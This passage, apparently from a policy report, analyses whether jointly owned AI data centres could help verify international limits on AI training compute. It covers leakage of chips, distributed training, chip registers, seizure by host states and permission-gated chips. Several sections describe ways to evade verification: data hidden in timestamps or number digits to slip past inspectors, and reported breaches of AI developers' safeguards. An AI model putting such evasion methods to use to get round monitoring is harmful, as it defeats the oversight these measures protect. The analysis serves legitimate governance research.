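| LUMI, Finland | EuroHPC, with a consortium of 11 countries | CSC (Finland) | about 4,600 |
| JUPITER, Germany | EuroHPC, with German funding | Jülich research centre | about 24,000 |
| Large EU gigafactory (planned) | a consortium under EU-based leadership | the consortium's host company | at least 40,000, later 100,000 |
| Abu Dhabi campus, first 200 megawatts | G42, with American partners | American companies, under the 2025 plan | about 130,000 |
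| New Carlisle, United States | Amazon | Amazon | about 700,000 |

The gigafactories will narrow the gap less than their name suggests. Four medium-sized sites would need at least 75,000 H100-equivalents each, and three large ones at least 100,000 each. At those minimums, the seven sites would have 600,000 in total, which is less than New Carlisle has now. Consortia may build more, but the EU will not pay extra for it. The sites would reach this size only in a second phase, which depends on an EU budget that governments have not yet agreed on. In the first phase, they need only 220,000 in total.

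If the capacity of the largest private site keeps doubling every seven months, it will exceed 5 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2028, when the first gigafactories might open. A gigafactory with 40,000 would then be less than a hundredth of that size. That pace may not last, but it would have to slow dramatically for the shared sites to catch up.

How much this matters for verification depends on what a treaty forbids. Repeating the training of Grok 4 would take all of JUPITER about 600 days, so a treaty that covered only the largest runs could almost ignore JUPITER. A complete large gigafactory could do the same training in a little under five months. If the limit were as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP that MIRI proposed, JUPITER could exceed it in about 29 hours, and inspectors would need far better records than EuroHPC's accounts of machine time.

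## How much AI development could go on outside the shared facilities?

A joint facility verifies only what happens on its own site, because foreign staff, shared bills and a joint admission desk all operate within that site. Even perfect records at JUPITER would reveal nothing about a nearby data centre. Secret enrichment plants left the same gap in the nuclear arrangements. For compute, the size of the gap depends on how many chips are outside the shared sites and how many a forbidden training run needs.

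### What 1 per cent of the world's chips could do

An H100 in training typically runs at about 40 per cent of its top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. In 100 days it does about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time takes about 29,000 chips. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents and a treaty put 99 per cent of them into joint facilities, the other 1 per cent would be the equivalent of 200,000 H100s, enough for about seven such runs at once.

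That stock figure is a year old. At the growth rate Epoch AI reports for chip sales, the total is now near 50 million, and 1 per cent of that is 500,000 chips.

Training runs have grown as well. Training Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 145,000 H100s 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. If that pace has held since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, the biggest runs are now near 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

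| Training run | Size in FLOP | H100s needed for 100 days | Runs that 500,000 H100s could do at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit proposed by MIRI | 10²⁴ | about 290 | about 1,700 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | about 5,800 | about 86 |
| Reporting threshold in President Biden's order | 10²⁶ | about 29,000 | 17 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 145,000 | 3 |
| Possible leading run in late 2026 | 5 × 10²⁷ | about 1.4 million | none |

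Whether a 1 per cent leak matters depends on the purpose of the treaty. If rivals mainly want to stop each other from secretly getting ahead, they could probably tolerate it, because 500,000 chips would take nearly ten months to complete a training run of the largest size. If the treaty aims to keep everyone below a fixed level of AI ability, as MIRI's does, the same leak would defeat that aim.

These figures could easily be off by a factor of two. Major developers now often train in an 8-bit number format, which roughly doubles an H100's speed and halves the number of chips a run needs. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about 1.5 times in either direction and does not cover every manufacturer. Comparing estimates this rough would not reveal a missing 1 per cent, so a treaty would need a count of individual chips.

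Covering 99 per cent is also far too optimistic. The seven planned EU gigafactories, at their minimum final size, would hold compute equal to about 1.2 per cent of today's stock. The five largest data centres that Epoch AI knows of together hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents. If joint owners took over all five, 91 per cent of the world's compute would still be outside, enough for more than 300 runs the size of Grok 4. Most of those outside chips are busy with other work, but an inspector at the joint sites could not tell whether some were being used for such a run instead.

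Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips might escape a stricter scheme. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, about 3 per cent of the world stock at the time. This excludes chips that Chinese customers rented abroad. The smuggled chips are presumably spread among many buyers, so they could not simply be combined to train one model, but in total they are enough for four training runs the size of Grok 4's.

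### Training in more than one place

The table assumes that all the chips for a run can exchange results about once a second, as they do in ordinary training. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes in 16-bit format, which would take 160 seconds to send over a line carrying 100 gigabits a second. Two distant sites joined by such a line would spend nearly all their time waiting. Developers can reduce the waiting by letting each site train its own copy of the model for longer before combining the copies, but the copies then diverge, and the model may learn less from the same amount of computing.

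In June 2026 Epoch AI described clusters made of several networked campuses as uncommon, though developers had shown that they could work below the scale of the leading models. Splitting a run across sites does not reduce the number of chips it needs, and may increase it, but smaller sites are harder for verifiers to find. Satellite images reliably reveal sites above about 10 megawatts, but a run spread over enough smaller ones might not show up at all.

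Runs that begin inside the shared site and finish outside are a particular problem for joint ownership. In the earlier example of a cap at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the declared run stopped 2.7 × 10²⁵ short. A partner that took the weights home could break the cap in 100 days with about 7,800 H100s, compared with 58,000 if it started from nothing. A stock of reactor fuel gives a bomb-maker a similar head start. The partners would therefore need rules on what happens to the weights after a run, as Scheinman argued for plutonium. Without such rules, their facility would make forbidden training elsewhere easier.

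But published models already give everyone a head start. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the best downloadable model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. In that field, at least, a partner that cheated by taking weights from a joint facility would gain months of progress rather than years.

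### Better algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If, for illustration, they cut it to a third each year, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take 145,000 H100s for 100 days now, 48,000 in a year and 16,000 in two years. If the world's stock of chips keeps growing 2.5 times a year, 1 per cent of it would grow from 500,000 chips to about 3.1 million over those two years. If that 1 per cent stayed outside the shared facilities, it could train three such models at once today and nearly 200 in two years.

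A treaty could respond by lowering its FLOP limit every year. At the same illustrative rate, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would fall to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ after four years, which roughly 360 H100s could reach in 100 days. By then the rule would cover a great many ordinary companies and universities, more than any plausible set of joint facilities could house.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that compute controls may affect when an ability spreads, and to whom, more than whether it spreads. Governments would have to use the delay to prepare. The researchers also warn that compute controls can miss small specialised models, including military ones, which may be dangerous without needing a large training run.

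This is a serious problem for any treaty based on compute, including one that relies on inspecting national sites. It is worse for joint ownership because a government can change a reporting threshold much faster than it can find partners for another data centre, which then takes years to plan and build.

### Progress from running models

A limit on training also doesn't cover what people can do with finished models. A model can often solve harder problems when it has more computing time for each one. Developers also use finished models to write practice tasks, grade answers and help with research on the next model. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling about every month.

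The 500,000 chips in the 1 per cent leak could run roughly five million copies of a model at once, each writing 50 word fragments a second. This assumes that the model uses 100 billion weights for each fragment, which takes about 200 billion operations, and that an H100 manages a tenth of its top speed on this work, which gives 500 fragments a second. If even a small fraction of those copies did useful AI research, the people running them might find better algorithms that would make the next forbidden training run smaller.

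The capacity to run AI models is growing faster than the arithmetic speed of the world's chips suggests, because running a model also depends on memory and on the connections between chips. Epoch AI finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while its raw computing power grew by a factor of 2.6.

Running a model can work with much slower connections between groups of chips than training one, so it can easily be spread across many sites. It is also what most customers pay for, so a data centre running research agents may look much like one that answers customer-service calls. Even if every large training run moved to a joint facility, verifying progress that comes from running models would also require inspecting the machines that serve ordinary users, or moving them to the facility.

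### Are chips like enriched uranium?

The case for shared data centres draws on the nuclear precedent, so it matters how closely chips resemble uranium. In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues note that both are hard to produce, and that enrichment and training are both long, costly processes that outsiders might monitor. They add that a chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it does the processing. On that comparison, a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant, which is what Urenco's partners shared.

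Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear technology. Each of the nuclear-related goods on the main exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a treaty could leave phones and laptops alone. These AI chips are also hard to stockpile because newer models soon make them obsolete, whereas enriched uranium stays useful for making bombs for decades.

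But chips are not radioactive, so customs officers cannot find them with the detectors they use for nuclear material. A chip can also return to ordinary use the day after a forbidden run, whereas uranium enriched to weapons grade has to be hidden or diluted. The biggest difference is that anyone with moderate skill can use an AI model once they have a copy of its weights. Sastry and colleagues point out that bomb designs alone have often not been enough to build a bomb, because a country still needs the material.

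AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons for three reasons. AI is useful throughout the economy, while nuclear technology has few uses. AI has no input that governments can withhold as they withhold plutonium. A country either has the bomb or does not, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

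The first objection is strong, especially against any plan to put all large data centres under common ownership. In 1946 the consultants proposed a monopoly over a technology that hardly any business used, but a similar monopoly over compute would include the machines that run search engines, online shops and office software.

The second seems too sweeping. Export controls have helped hold China to a small share of the world's compute, although smuggling has weakened them. The essay expects Chinese companies to catch up in making chips, which would weaken the controls further, but they are still behind. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI. Horinger's capacity is about 78,000 H100-equivalents, enough to repeat the training of Grok 4 in a little over six months.

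The third objection may help the case for verification. Losing enough uranium for one bomb would be a disaster, so nuclear inspectors have to look for very small losses. If the value of AI rises gradually, a country that hides a small share of its chips gets a somewhat weaker model, and its rivals might tolerate that risk. But according to the essay, superintelligence could give its creator a lasting advantage, in which case a small share of hidden chips would matter much more.

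*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics in this literature mention that digital technology is hard to detect, that private companies play the leading role in AI, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful despite such differences, largely because it can help people find ambitious ideas and recognise ones that would fail. Shared data centres might not work as well as Urenco did, because inspectors could measure Urenco's enriched uranium and nobody could copy it.

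### Chip registers and conditional sales

Governments could also try to shrink the part of the world's compute that nobody inspects. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement for this purpose in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under it, countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking equipment would refuse to sell large quantities of the chips to any country that had not accepted safeguards from an international AI agency. The NPT restricts nuclear exports in a similar way.

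The agreement would develop in four phases. In the first, each advanced chip would get a unique identity in a register, which could begin with reports from just six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). In the second, sellers and buyers would record every transfer, and auditors would make random checks. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible. In the third, manufacturers would build security features into the chips. In the fourth, members would withhold chips from countries that stayed outside the safeguards, including any that tried to attract business as an unregulated "compute haven".

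Auditors could detect missing chips by checking a small random sample. If 29,000 of 50 million registered chips had disappeared, enough for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP, auditors who asked to see 5,200 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. They might not have to travel. Under one proposal, a trusted computer sends a chip a coded request and times the response. Since no signal travels faster than light, a correct response within a thousandth of a second proves that the chip is less than 150 kilometres away.

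Another chip feature would give each of several parties a veto over a large run, because the chips would start it only after all the parties had approved it cryptographically. Co-owners of a data centre might want that power, and chips with this feature could provide it even at a site owned entirely by Amazon, though the hardware is not ready.

Belfield acknowledges that the agreement encourages smuggling, research into methods that need fewer chips, and attempts by excluded countries to make their own. It is also hard to apply to chips already sold, though these will soon be a small part of the total. A register shows where a chip is, but not whether its owner is misusing it there. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes addressing this with inspectors who work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, and argues that they could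 make unapproved runs extremely difficult to hide.

None of this requires joint ownership. The register depends on the manufacturers, the conditions on sales depend on the exporting governments, and the inspectors need permission to enter.

### Making large outside sites illegal

Governments could also apply the 1946 rule to compute by letting only listed sites hold more than a certain number of AI chips. Any unlisted site with more chips than that would then be a violation, whatever the chips were computing.

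Outside observers are getting better at finding such sites. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity in early 2025, while Epoch AI's newer one covered 44 per cent by September 2026. Intelligence agencies can presumably do better than a research organisation with purchased satellite images. But a rule like this needs a size limit, and everything below the limit stays legal. At a limit of 10,000 H100s, a country could have 15 lawful sites that together held enough chips for a training run the size of Grok 4's. MIRI's far lower limit of 16 chips would make those sites illegal, but satellites cannot find clusters that small, so inspectors would have to rely on the register and on informants.

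The rule works equally well if the listed sites are national ones that accept inspectors. Joint ownership would make the rule stricter only if the treaty also banned large national sites, and the joint facilities would then have to replace nearly all the world's large data centres.

Shared sites could make a more modest contribution by offering computing time to countries that would otherwise buy chips. A government with 50,000 chips on its own territory can expel the inspectors and keep the chips, whereas the operator of a site abroad can cut off a country renting the same number within minutes. Each country that rented instead of buying would reduce the number of chips outside the inspected system. An American cloud company could offer the same service from a national data centre, but a government worried about being cut off for political reasons might prefer a shared site where it had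 a vote.

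## Would shared sites spread the technology or be seized by their host?

A government that rents time at a shared site has no chips of its own to misuse. But its engineers may work close to other countries' models, and the host state's police control the building. Compared with an inspected national site, a joint facility may therefore carry a greater risk that partners take the technology home or that the host expels them and keeps the machines.

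### What partners could take

A copy of a model's weights would be the most valuable thing to take. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. To run it, the thief would need about $750,000 worth of chips, since holding the model in memory takes 25 H100s with 80 gigabytes each.

Pakistan needed about a decade to get from Khan's centrifuge drawings to weapons-grade uranium, which gave other governments time to try to block its purchases of parts. They would not have that time if model weights were stolen, because a thief who already had the chips could be running the model within days. The weights would also be practically impossible to recover, since the thief may have made more copies and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice the theft.

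Stolen model weights lose their value faster than stolen centrifuge drawings. Published models can match the stolen one within months, whereas Iran was installing centrifuges based on Khan's drawings some 30 years after he copied them.

Training methods probably stay useful for longer than model weights, since a partner that learns them can build its next model as well as copy the current one. They are also much easier to smuggle out. Harack and colleagues warn that even an inspector who can read all the data leaving a site may miss a message hidden in timestamps or in the last digits of numbers, which look like noise. Suppose a site sends out 100 gigabytes a day and a thief hides stolen material in 1 per cent of it. Two terabytes of weights would take five and a half years to get out, but a one-megabyte description of the training method would take less than two minutes. An engineer could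 also remember the important parts of the method.

Hardware details are less dangerous. Knowing how a site connects its chips and recovers from failures would help a partner build its own data centre, but the partner would still have to buy the chips.

Tenants could also steal technology from one another. In *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, Feldman (2026) warns that a Chinese company doesn't need to hack a Silicon Valley company if it can rent a server next to that company's. Any cloud company can have this problem, but a joint facility may be obliged to admit tenants from every partner country.

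### How well developers protect their models now

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights in a report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At each higher level, the developer should be able to stop more capable attackers.

| Level | Attackers the developer should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
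| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers |

Leading developers seem to be at about level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Financial Times report of 4 December that security reviews put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below that level. Anthropic objected that RAND had done the assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic's own risk report in August had described sophisticated insiders and state hackers using previously unknown flaws as "out of scope" for its safeguards, and added that no leading developer could meet that standard.

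This is some progress since September 2024, when *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* found no company at level 3. Recent incidents suggest that even a level 3 rating may be too high. In 2026 a few contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the flaw stayed open for several weeks, although nobody took any weights. In September 2026, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI.

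A joint facility would need better protection than this, because some of its insiders might be working for a foreign intelligence service. But if a capable state can already steal weights from a national site, letting its engineers into a joint one adds less risk than it first appears. That extra risk will grow if national sites reach levels 4 and 5.

### Open and closed designs

Urenco and Eurodif suggest two ways to run a joint data centre. In an open design, like Urenco's in its early years, engineers from every partner would write training code, schedule jobs and hold administrator passwords. They would probably notice a forbidden training run, but they would also learn how to build the model and might be able to copy it.

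In a closed design, as at Eurodif, one partner would run the machines and the others would receive only the output. They might get answers from a finished model, or machine time for their own work without access to other partners' work. This protects secrets better, though less well than at Eurodif. Eurodif's partners could learn nothing from the enriched uranium about the barriers used to produce it, but a partner that receives a model's answers can train its own model on them and acquire some of the same abilities, a technique called distillation.

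Under the closed design, partners would also lose most of the ability to watch each other that was supposed to help verification, and would learn little more than inspectors do at a national site. As models become more powerful, the case for keeping foreign staff away from them gets stronger, but other countries will also want to know more about what is happening inside. It seems impossible to get the full benefit of both designs.

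Whether an open design is better depends on who the partners are. Urenco's founders all already had centrifuges, but an American developer that invited engineers from a country with no comparable model would give away much more than it received. An open design makes most sense for partners at a similar level, or for a project that intends to publish its model anyway, since a partner that stole the weights would then gain only a little time.

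Encryption may allow a compromise on the weights. Harack and colleagues describe a site that encrypts everything it sends out with two keys, one held by each side, so that neither can read the output alone. In one version, a neutral party holds a third key. The partners' engineers could then work on the training without being able to take home a usable copy through the site's normal output channels, though they would still remember what they learned. The finished model has to be decrypted before anyone can use it, so the partners would also need to run it on machines they controlled together.

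### What a host would gain by seizing the site

A government can expel inspectors from a national data centre too, but it then keeps only the chips it already controlled. At a joint facility, it would also get its partners' share. Suppose three countries each pay for a third of a site with 100,000 H100s. If the host seized the site, it would triple the number of these chips it could use. Running at 40 per cent of top speed, the 100,000 chips could finish a training run the size of GPT-4's in six days, one of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, and one the size of Grok 4's in a little under five months.

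A host that seized the site might also find its partners' models on the machines. The partners could prevent this by encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys at home, or by wiping the machines remotely before the host cut the connection. Models running during the seizure would be the hardest to protect, because chips need the weights in readable form unless they support confidential computing.

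A host that seized the site would already supply its electricity and water, but would have to replace foreign engineers and find spare parts. Exporting governments could block chip sales to the host, which would have few other suppliers. Losing the manufacturers' software updates would take longer to do harm, since ordinary AI chips run without their maker's permission. If the site had 100,000 chips, 10 per cent failed each year and the host had no spares, 81,000 would still work after two years.

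Growth in computing power elsewhere would reduce the value of the seized chips much faster than breakdowns would. The site's 100,000 H100s are about 0.2 per cent of today's world stock. If that stock keeps growing 2.5 times a year, the surviving 81,000 would be less than 0.03 per cent of it two years later. Even a site as large as New Carlisle would need about seven months for a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which may be the size of today's largest. If the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, next year's largest would take the same site nearly three years.

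This reassuring argument assumes that everyone else keeps building. Under a treaty that capped training runs at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, other countries would stay under the cap, and the host could pass it in 58 days with 100,000 H100s. A host would therefore be most tempted to seize a joint facility under the kind of treaty that the facility is meant to help verify.

### Compared with an enrichment plant

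A data centre is probably a little easier to seize and misuse than an enrichment plant. Police could take over either site in the same way, but a host that wants bomb material would then have to reconnect thousands of centrifuges or reprogramme the flow through them, whereas it could start a forbidden computing job on AI chips the same day.

Chips are also easier to move. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Nvidia's H100 and H200 are portable enough to smuggle, although some other designs, such as Cerebras's WSE-3, are much harder to steal. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would fill roughly 80 lorries. The host would still need about 100 megawatts of power to run them all, but it could divide them among smaller sites that satellites might miss.

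A host would find it harder to benefit from seizing a shared data centre than from seizing a uranium enrichment plant. Once converted, Urenco's plant at Gronau could do the separative work for a bomb in about 14 hours. A bomb stays useful for decades and may deter other countries from taking the plant back. A host that seized a data centre could try to train a model, but that model might be overtaken within months, and the host's partners could withhold keys, software and future chips. The comparison would change if a single training run could produce a decisive and lasting military advantage. Nobody knows whether one could, so governments that take the possibility seriously should worry more about seizure than this comparison alone would justify.

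A host may prefer threatening seizure to carrying it out. Brookings warns that countries with large foreign-owned data centres could gain influence over American decisions during a crisis, because moving the machines elsewhere would be slow and costly. Local law may also allow the host to demand data or change how a site operates without expelling anyone. However, CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes an uneven mutual dependence, in which the United States relies on Gulf states to expand AI quickly and they rely on it for the technology. A host that expects to buy much more compute than it already has would lose a lot by seizing what is there.

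### Chips that need permission to run

The partners could make seizure less useful by buying chips that run only with the partners' approval. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with a guarantee processor, a second processor that can enforce rules on the main processor and prove to outsiders what the main processor has done. A tamper-resistant enclosure protects both.

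At a joint facility, the operator would send each partner a request listing the chips it wanted to use, the job and an expiry time. Each partner that agreed would sign the request with a secret key kept in its own country. The guarantee processors would hold matching public keys, which can be used to check signatures but not to create them. If the signatures were valid, the request would serve as a licence, and the chips would run until it expired. A host that had expelled its partners could not forge their signatures or reuse an old licence.

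The longer the licence, the more computing a host could do after seizing the site. With 100,000 H100s, 30 days would be enough for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, and seven days would be enough to train another GPT-4. A one-day licence would limit the host to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the site would then depend on its partners' cooperation every day.

That dependence is the main objection to the idea, because any partner could withhold its signature over an unrelated dispute. At $2 per chip-hour, each idle day would cost the site $4.8 million. Stopping a computing job is also much easier than blocking a sale of enriched uranium, because a partner can do it just by not signing.

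Majority approval would make the veto less dangerous. If any two of three partners could approve a job, the host could not run the site alone and no single partner could shut it down. Honest mistakes would also cause fewer stoppages. If each partner independently failed to sign on 1 per cent of days, a site that needed all three signatures would stop on about 11 days a year, while one that needed two would stop roughly once in nine years. However, the host would need only one accomplice to take control, or two if the site had five partners and required three signatures.

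Aarne and Petrie also consider supermajority voting and a baseline set of rules that would apply to the chips during a dispute. These rules might let the chips keep serving existing users but block new training. This seems better than a complete shutdown, although the host could then use the chips to run models for its own research.

Rivals would also have to trust the chips. Aarne and Petrie describe a design that uses two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, and locks the chip if their outputs differ. They suggest that doubling the security parts might raise the extra cost from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent, which would be tolerable. They also consider having each bloc build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, but they would not have it build the other's guarantee processors, because it could hide a flaw that let it restrict those chips.

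Factories would need supervision too. Aarne and Petrie suggest examining about one finished device in 1,000. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. A host that wanted to train a large model on tampered chips would need tens of thousands of them, so inspectors would almost certainly find some. But one compromised device may be enough to extract a powerful model, and inspectors would have only a one in 1,000 chance of catching it. The chips could therefore protect against seizure much better than against theft.

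No chip of this kind seems to be ready for use between rivals. Some useful open-source components exist, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra for security hardware and seL4 for software, but Aarne and Petrie expect existing commercial designs to have serious security limitations. A host that seized the chips could also attack them in its own laboratories for as long as it liked. Partners who build a joint facility in the next few years should assume that a determined host could eventually make the chips run.

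### Attacks from outside

Foreign partners could also lose the site to an attack by a third party. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* calls this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size. Brookings reports that the attack caused structural damage and interrupted power, and that the water used to put out the fires caused further damage. Banking apps stopped working across the Emirates, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Iran's Attacks on Digital Infrastructure* (2026).

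Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence work. A joint facility could easily face the same problem. If one partner used its share for military purposes, that partner's enemies would have a reason to bomb chips that belonged to all the partners. The partners may want to ban such work for this reason alone.

Brookings points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee a data centre's physical safety. Reinforced buildings and air defences are expensive and may not stop repeated attacks by cheap drones, which can also hit the power supply. Its paper sets out questions for further research and does not estimate how likely such attacks are, so it is weak evidence against building abroad in general. The Middle East Institute's *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* argues that the Gulf states will continue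 with their AI projects. Experts told Axios for *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) that American data centres could also be vulnerable to physical strikes and cyberattacks, and that national security agencies have little spare capacity to replace lost machines.

The same fragility may discourage a host from seizing a large site, because it would have to defend the site against its former partners, who could put it out of action by damaging the transformers or cooling. But the machines would be safer from those partners if the host had already moved them underground to protect them from enemies. An attack would also come too late if the host had already finished a model and copied the weights elsewhere.

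### Where to build

A neutral host has less reason to favour one partner over another, which makes it attractive to rivals. But a small neutral country could gain a lot by seizing the site. A host with 50,000 H100s would triple its stock by taking 100,000 more. The host may also be unable to defend the site, and attackers might not treat it as neutral if the machines were doing work for their enemies. A small neutral data centre used only for verification would be much less tempting to seize.

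The strongest partner would gain the least, as was true of France at Eurodif. The United States already controls roughly 35 million H100-equivalents, so another 100,000 would add about 0.3 per cent. But the weaker partners would have little hope of getting their machines or money back, as Iran found when it fell out with France. Joining would also make them more dependent on the country whose power they may have wanted to balance.

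Dividing the facility among sites in each partner country offers the best protection against seizure. Suppose three countries each host 33,000 H100 chips and are each entitled to a third of the total computing time. A host that seized its local site would get no more compute than it was already entitled to, and would lose access to the other two sites. It could still use the seized chips in secret, and they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months.

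Several sites would also limit the damage from an attack. AGSI, a research institute that studies the Gulf states, recommends that those states plan to use one another's infrastructure in an emergency. But connections would be slower for the largest training runs, and inspectors would have to visit three sites instead of one.

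## Which states and companies would join, and on what terms?

Putting a site in each partner country would protect the partners from one another, but they would first have to agree to share facilities. Researchers have drawn up plans for the United States and its allies, and for a group of mid-sized economies that excludes both the United States and China. A partnership between the United States and China would help verification most, but so far the two governments have agreed to little more than talks and a warning channel.

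### The United States and its allies

Besides the Secure Chips Agreement, Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a partnership, led by the US government, that would train the largest models. The other members would be allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Canada, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Amazon and Anthropic.

People often call this kind of plan a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory whose members share the cost of particle accelerators. Belfield prefers to compare it with the F-35 fighter programme, because AI has far more military uses than particle physics. The United States runs that programme, and its allies are grouped into tiers that differ in what they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft.

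Belfield ranks the allied partnership against a project run by private companies and one run by a single government, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| Quality of the project | Private | National | US-led allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate (people widely accept it as fair) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe (it releases only well-tested models) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial (it avoids a harmful race) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
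| Peaceful (it is unlikely to provoke a conflict) | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The allied partnership ranks first on five of the seven qualities and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and Belfield says the field has reached no consensus on them. The seven qualities do not include ease of verification, and the table omits the strongest alternative to joint ownership, which is a private or national project that accepts foreign inspectors.

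The partnership would probably not be a joint facility in the sense used here, because the United States would make the main decisions. Belfield expects it to notify and consult its partners without giving them a formal vote, since a vote could end in deadlock or go against it. The machines would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them and vet the staff.

Allies would still have some influence, because the United States needs their companies to make advanced chips. These include the Dutch company ASML, Taiwan's TSMC and several Japanese and South Korean firms. The allies could threaten to build a rival project, but Belfield considers this only a second-best option for them, partly because the East Asian allies rely on the United States for defence.

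In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy also want democracies to pool their land, power, capital and supply chains to build together. They worry that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would use it for repression at home and military dominance abroad. Countries can pool resources this way without changing who owns any data centre. A coalition that aims to stay ahead of China would also have little reason to let Chinese inspectors see the size of its lead.

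### Mid-sized economies without the superpowers

Abecassis and colleagues propose a partnership of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers, useful data and some compute, but not enough compute to keep up alone. The partnership is meant to protect its members' sovereignty, democratic values, competitiveness, capacity to innovate and national security. Abecassis and colleagues fear that a country that depends on American or Chinese models could have its data copied or its service cut off in a dispute, and that a country that avoids those models would fall behind.

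The members would share a few core facilities, fewer than the number of participating countries. Each member would contribute money, machines, data or staff, and could receive rights to the models in proportion to its contribution. Appointed managers would run the project under the members' oversight, so not every decision would need consensus. This arrangement is much closer to joint ownership than Belfield's plan is.

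Verification is not among the blueprint's aims, and the word appears only in an endnote, which suggests that better hardware security and verification could one day make it safer to rent machines from foreign companies. That would help renters check the machines' owners, but it would not show other countries what the partnership was training. Ben Harack, who led the Oxford study of verification, co-wrote the blueprint, so the omission probably reflects the project's purpose rather than unfamiliarity with the subject.

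Abecassis and colleagues want the partnership to strengthen its members' armed forces, and they object that the licence for Meta's Llama models forbids most military uses. This military goal would make a verification treaty harder to agree on, because members who joined for it would be unlikely to accept a ban on military work at the shared sites.

The partnership would also begin with very little compute. In October 2025 the known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States totaled 79,000 H100-equivalents, about a ninth of what New Carlisle holds now. Even if these countries opened all their machines to inspection, the United States and China would learn almost nothing about each other.

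### Why trust makes sharing easier and less useful

Rival governments have a great deal to verify because they distrust each other, but for the same reason they don't want each other's engineers in a shared data centre. Sharing one is fairly easy for governments that trust each other, but they have little to verify.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affects the value of joint ownership. Suppose a government thinks an ally has a 2 per cent chance of cheating on a treaty and a rival has a 40 per cent chance. Suppose also that intelligence agencies alone would catch half of all cheating, inspectors at national sites would raise this to 70 per cent, and joint ownership would raise it to 80 per cent.

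| Chance of undetected cheating | By an ally | By a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence alone | 1% | 20% |
| Inspected national sites | 0.6% | 12% |
| Joint ownership | 0.4% | 8% |

In this example, replacing inspected national sites with joint ones is worth 20 times as much between rivals as between allies. But a government that expects a rival to cheat will also expect it to steal, so letting the rival's engineers in becomes more dangerous too. Inspection alone provides two-thirds of the total improvement and exposes fewer secrets. If the numbers are roughly right, rivals would have good reason to stop at inspection.

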